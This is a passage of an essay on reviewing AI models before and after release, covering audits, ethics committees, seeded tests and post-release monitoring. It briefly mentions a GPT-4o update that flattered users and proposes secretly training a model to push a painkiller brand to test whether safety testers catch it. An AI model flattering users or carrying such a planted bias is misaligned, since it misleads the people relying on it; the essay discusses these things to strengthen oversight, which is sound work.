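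Other people may still prevent harm after a model is released. Someone who uses a model to design a virus needs physical materials to make it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends combining safeguards on models with checks on DNA-synthesis companies' customers and the sequences they order. There is no such second barrier for a fake video or a phishing message.

The pessimistic conclusion is therefore too broad. It is most convincing when a company rushes to publish a model's weights, or when nobody thought to test for the harm. It is least convincing for the risk that someone uses a hosted flagship model to build a weapon, because developers look for that risk and can still act after release.

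### Better technology and more money

The optimistic argument is that AI review should succeed because it is technical and well funded. Testers can measure what a model does, and leading developers can afford far more staff and computing power than a university committee of volunteers.

These advantages mainly help reviewers recognise harm. Suppose reviewers see 60 per cent of harmful releases and recognise the harm in 70 per cent of those, and managers act effectively on 60 per cent of the warnings. The company would stop about 25 per cent of harmful releases (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6). Tests that revealed the harm in every release reviewers saw would raise that only to 36 per cent, because many releases would still escape review and managers would still fail to act effectively on some warnings.

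Measurement can also lead reviewers to discount judgement. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it gave favourable figures more weight than some testers' doubts. A committee without any figures might have taken those testers more seriously.

Money also does not guarantee openness or independence. For *Looking before we leap* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, drew on published studies, interviews and workshops. It found that company ethics committees tended to have more resources than academic ones but were less open about their decisions. Deng and colleagues found that a company culture of speed and innovation discouraged researchers from considering harm to society. A bigger testing budget would not by itself change that.

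Aviation is a better precedent for the optimists because it is technical, expensive and very safe. But its safety also depends on outside approval of designs, mandatory incident reporting and checks throughout an aircraft's life. AI developers have much of the technology and money but only some of this outside supervision.

There is also little direct evidence either way. Williams and Scurrell propose future research comparing how many problems developers find alone with how many they find with outside evaluators. Until someone makes that comparison, we can tell from large budgets how much effort companies put into testing, but not how much harm the testing catches.

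### Checking the reviewers

Seeded test cases would help measure how well reviewers recognise danger. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute have written six mock AI and data science proposals to train ethics committees. A seeded test would need new proposals of this kind, because committee members may have seen the published ones.

An AI developer could test its safety testers in the same way. One team might secretly train a model to recommend a particular brand of painkiller, then give the testers both that model and a normal version. If the testers missed the problem, the company would learn of a weakness in its testing without putting anyone at risk. The normal version would show whether the testers raise false alarms.

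A useful estimate of how often testers catch flaws takes more than a handful of cases. If testers found 8 of 10 planted flaws, their true success rate could plausibly be from 44 to 97 per cent. With 24 of 30, the range would narrow to about 61 to 92 per cent. Creating 30 realistic flaws would take skilled staff away from other work, and success with planted flaws might not carry over to dangers that nobody has imagined. But a company can run the tests between launches, so they need not delay a release.

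Independent duplicate review addresses both inconsistency and conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of auditing. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice in AI, auditors accept much of what a company says without checking it. At the second, auditors can reproduce the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. Brundage and colleagues recommend this second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

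The auditing proposal includes very rough cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. A company with hundreds of millions of users should be able to afford either, but a small one might not. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might benefit from more auditing, which is a reason to check their estimates but does not make the proposal wrong.

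Time may be a bigger problem than money. An audit at the second level takes months, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, only two months after GPT-6 Astra. If every model had to wait for a full audit, customers would lose useful improvements, including safety improvements. Auditing a random sample of models after release would avoid this delay, though it would come too late to prevent some harms. Because any model might be chosen, companies would have to prepare every one for an audit.

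Auditors need supervision too. A company that chooses and pays its auditor may look for a lenient one, as applicants in GAO's undercover test could shop for a lenient review board. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, and limiting how much auditors depend on the companies they examine. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest, but two auditors with the same training could still overlook the same danger.

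### Publishing what review covers

When a developer announces that it cancelled one model, outsiders learn very little about its review process. They also need to know how many models and updates the company considered, and how many it tested, changed, delayed or released unaltered. These counts would help them distinguish a busy review process from one that rarely examines anything.

Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how many AI audits take place and how good they are. Williams and Scurrell suggest measuring the share of identified risks for which a developer has a test, a normal result to compare against and a threshold for raising the alarm. This would expose the gap if a company had tests for adults but none for young children. It would not measure the quality of the tests, so a company could improve its figure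 by adding weak ones.

Collecting these numbers would take little time or money and would not delay a release. The greater danger is that publishing them would change what people report. Partnership on AI warns that authors will conceal serious risks if reviewers penalise them for being candid. A company that reports ten delayed models might also look more reckless than a rival that never looks for problems. Every large developer would therefore have to report the same categories, and an auditor would have to check a sample of the figures.

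### Carrying concerns to the next version

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors disclose earlier ethics flags to the next conference they submit to. AI developers could adapt this by keeping a record of unresolved concerns for each family of models. Reviewers of a new version would then see what had worried reviewers of the previous one, even if the testers had changed.

Brundage and colleagues would go further by letting an approval lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might approve a model on condition that it cannot send email without a user's permission. If the company removed that restriction, the model would need a new review. This would help catch risky updates that are too small to count as launches.

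Reviewing a model again after it changes would also create work, because developers change their products constantly and experts do not agree on how large a change should trigger a review. If every correction required new approval, a developer might postpone urgent repairs. It could instead rerun automated tests after each change and call in human reviewers only when the results shifted or the model gained a new ability. But a subtle change, such as more flattery, may not show up in the tests.

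### Reviewing earlier

Several proposals would move part of the review earlier, while changes are still easy to make. Partnership on AI recommends discussing consequences when researchers first choose their ideas, and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends several reviews for high-risk projects, including one before publication. Early review would also cover models that a company plans to use only internally.

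One of the larger projects that Bernstein and colleagues describe was a Stanford team's plan to build AI tutors. The ethics panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on the students who were easiest to engage. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with varied groups of students. It could make these decisions far more easily before building the system than after.

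Researchers may not keep the promises they make in a proposal, so Stanford planned to look at each project again in its annual grant report. But according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, continuous review could require several times as many hours from committee members, many of whom are unpaid. Committees might also duplicate one another's work or give contradictory advice.

The objection about delay is strongest for early reviews, because a slow one can stop useful research before anyone knows what it would have found. The American tuberculosis projects suspended in 2025 illustrate this risk. AI research also moves quickly, and Partnership on AI lists reviews that cannot keep up with it among the mistakes most likely to make researchers resent the process.

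Bloomfield and colleagues suggest some protections against delay. Researchers would classify their own data with a simple tool, and a committee would check the result by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal the committee's decision to an independent body, which is difficult or impossible with the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. Officials would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak. A deadline helps only if the committee has enough staff, since an overworked committee could meet the deadline by approving everything.

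*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise recommends matching the amount of review to the risk, both before research begins and while it is under way. This would spare most projects a long wait, but someone must still sort projects by risk at the start, and a dangerous project misclassified as low-risk might get no further attention.

### Watching what happens after release

Monitoring can reveal harms that nobody foresaw. Williams and Scurrell want outside evaluators to track how models affect different age groups, much as drug regulators look for side effects after approving a medicine. Much longer conversations might mean that adults find a chatbot useful but that some teenagers are becoming dependent on it, a difference that an average across all users would hide.

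To separate the groups, the company would need to know or estimate its users' ages, which reduces their privacy. It would also have to work out whether the chatbot made teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers were more likely to use it. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that the cause is hard to establish, and that companies can influence the outside evaluators who examine them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that ethics committees revisit a sample of research two or three years after publication to see who used it and whether the feared effects occurred. Committees would finally get feedback on their predictions. But the institute notes that companies were selling image generators less than a year after the research behind them appeared, so a review after two years would be too late to influence the first products.

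Monitoring does not hold back useful work, but somebody may get hurt before the company notices a problem. In the earlier invented example, review stopped 25 per cent of harmful releases. If monitoring led the company to correct half of the rest, review and monitoring together would eventually deal with about 63 per cent, though some of the harm would already have happened.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first run the model on its own servers for several months and look for misuse. Researchers who need their own copy would have to wait, but the developer could still withhold the weights if it found serious problems.
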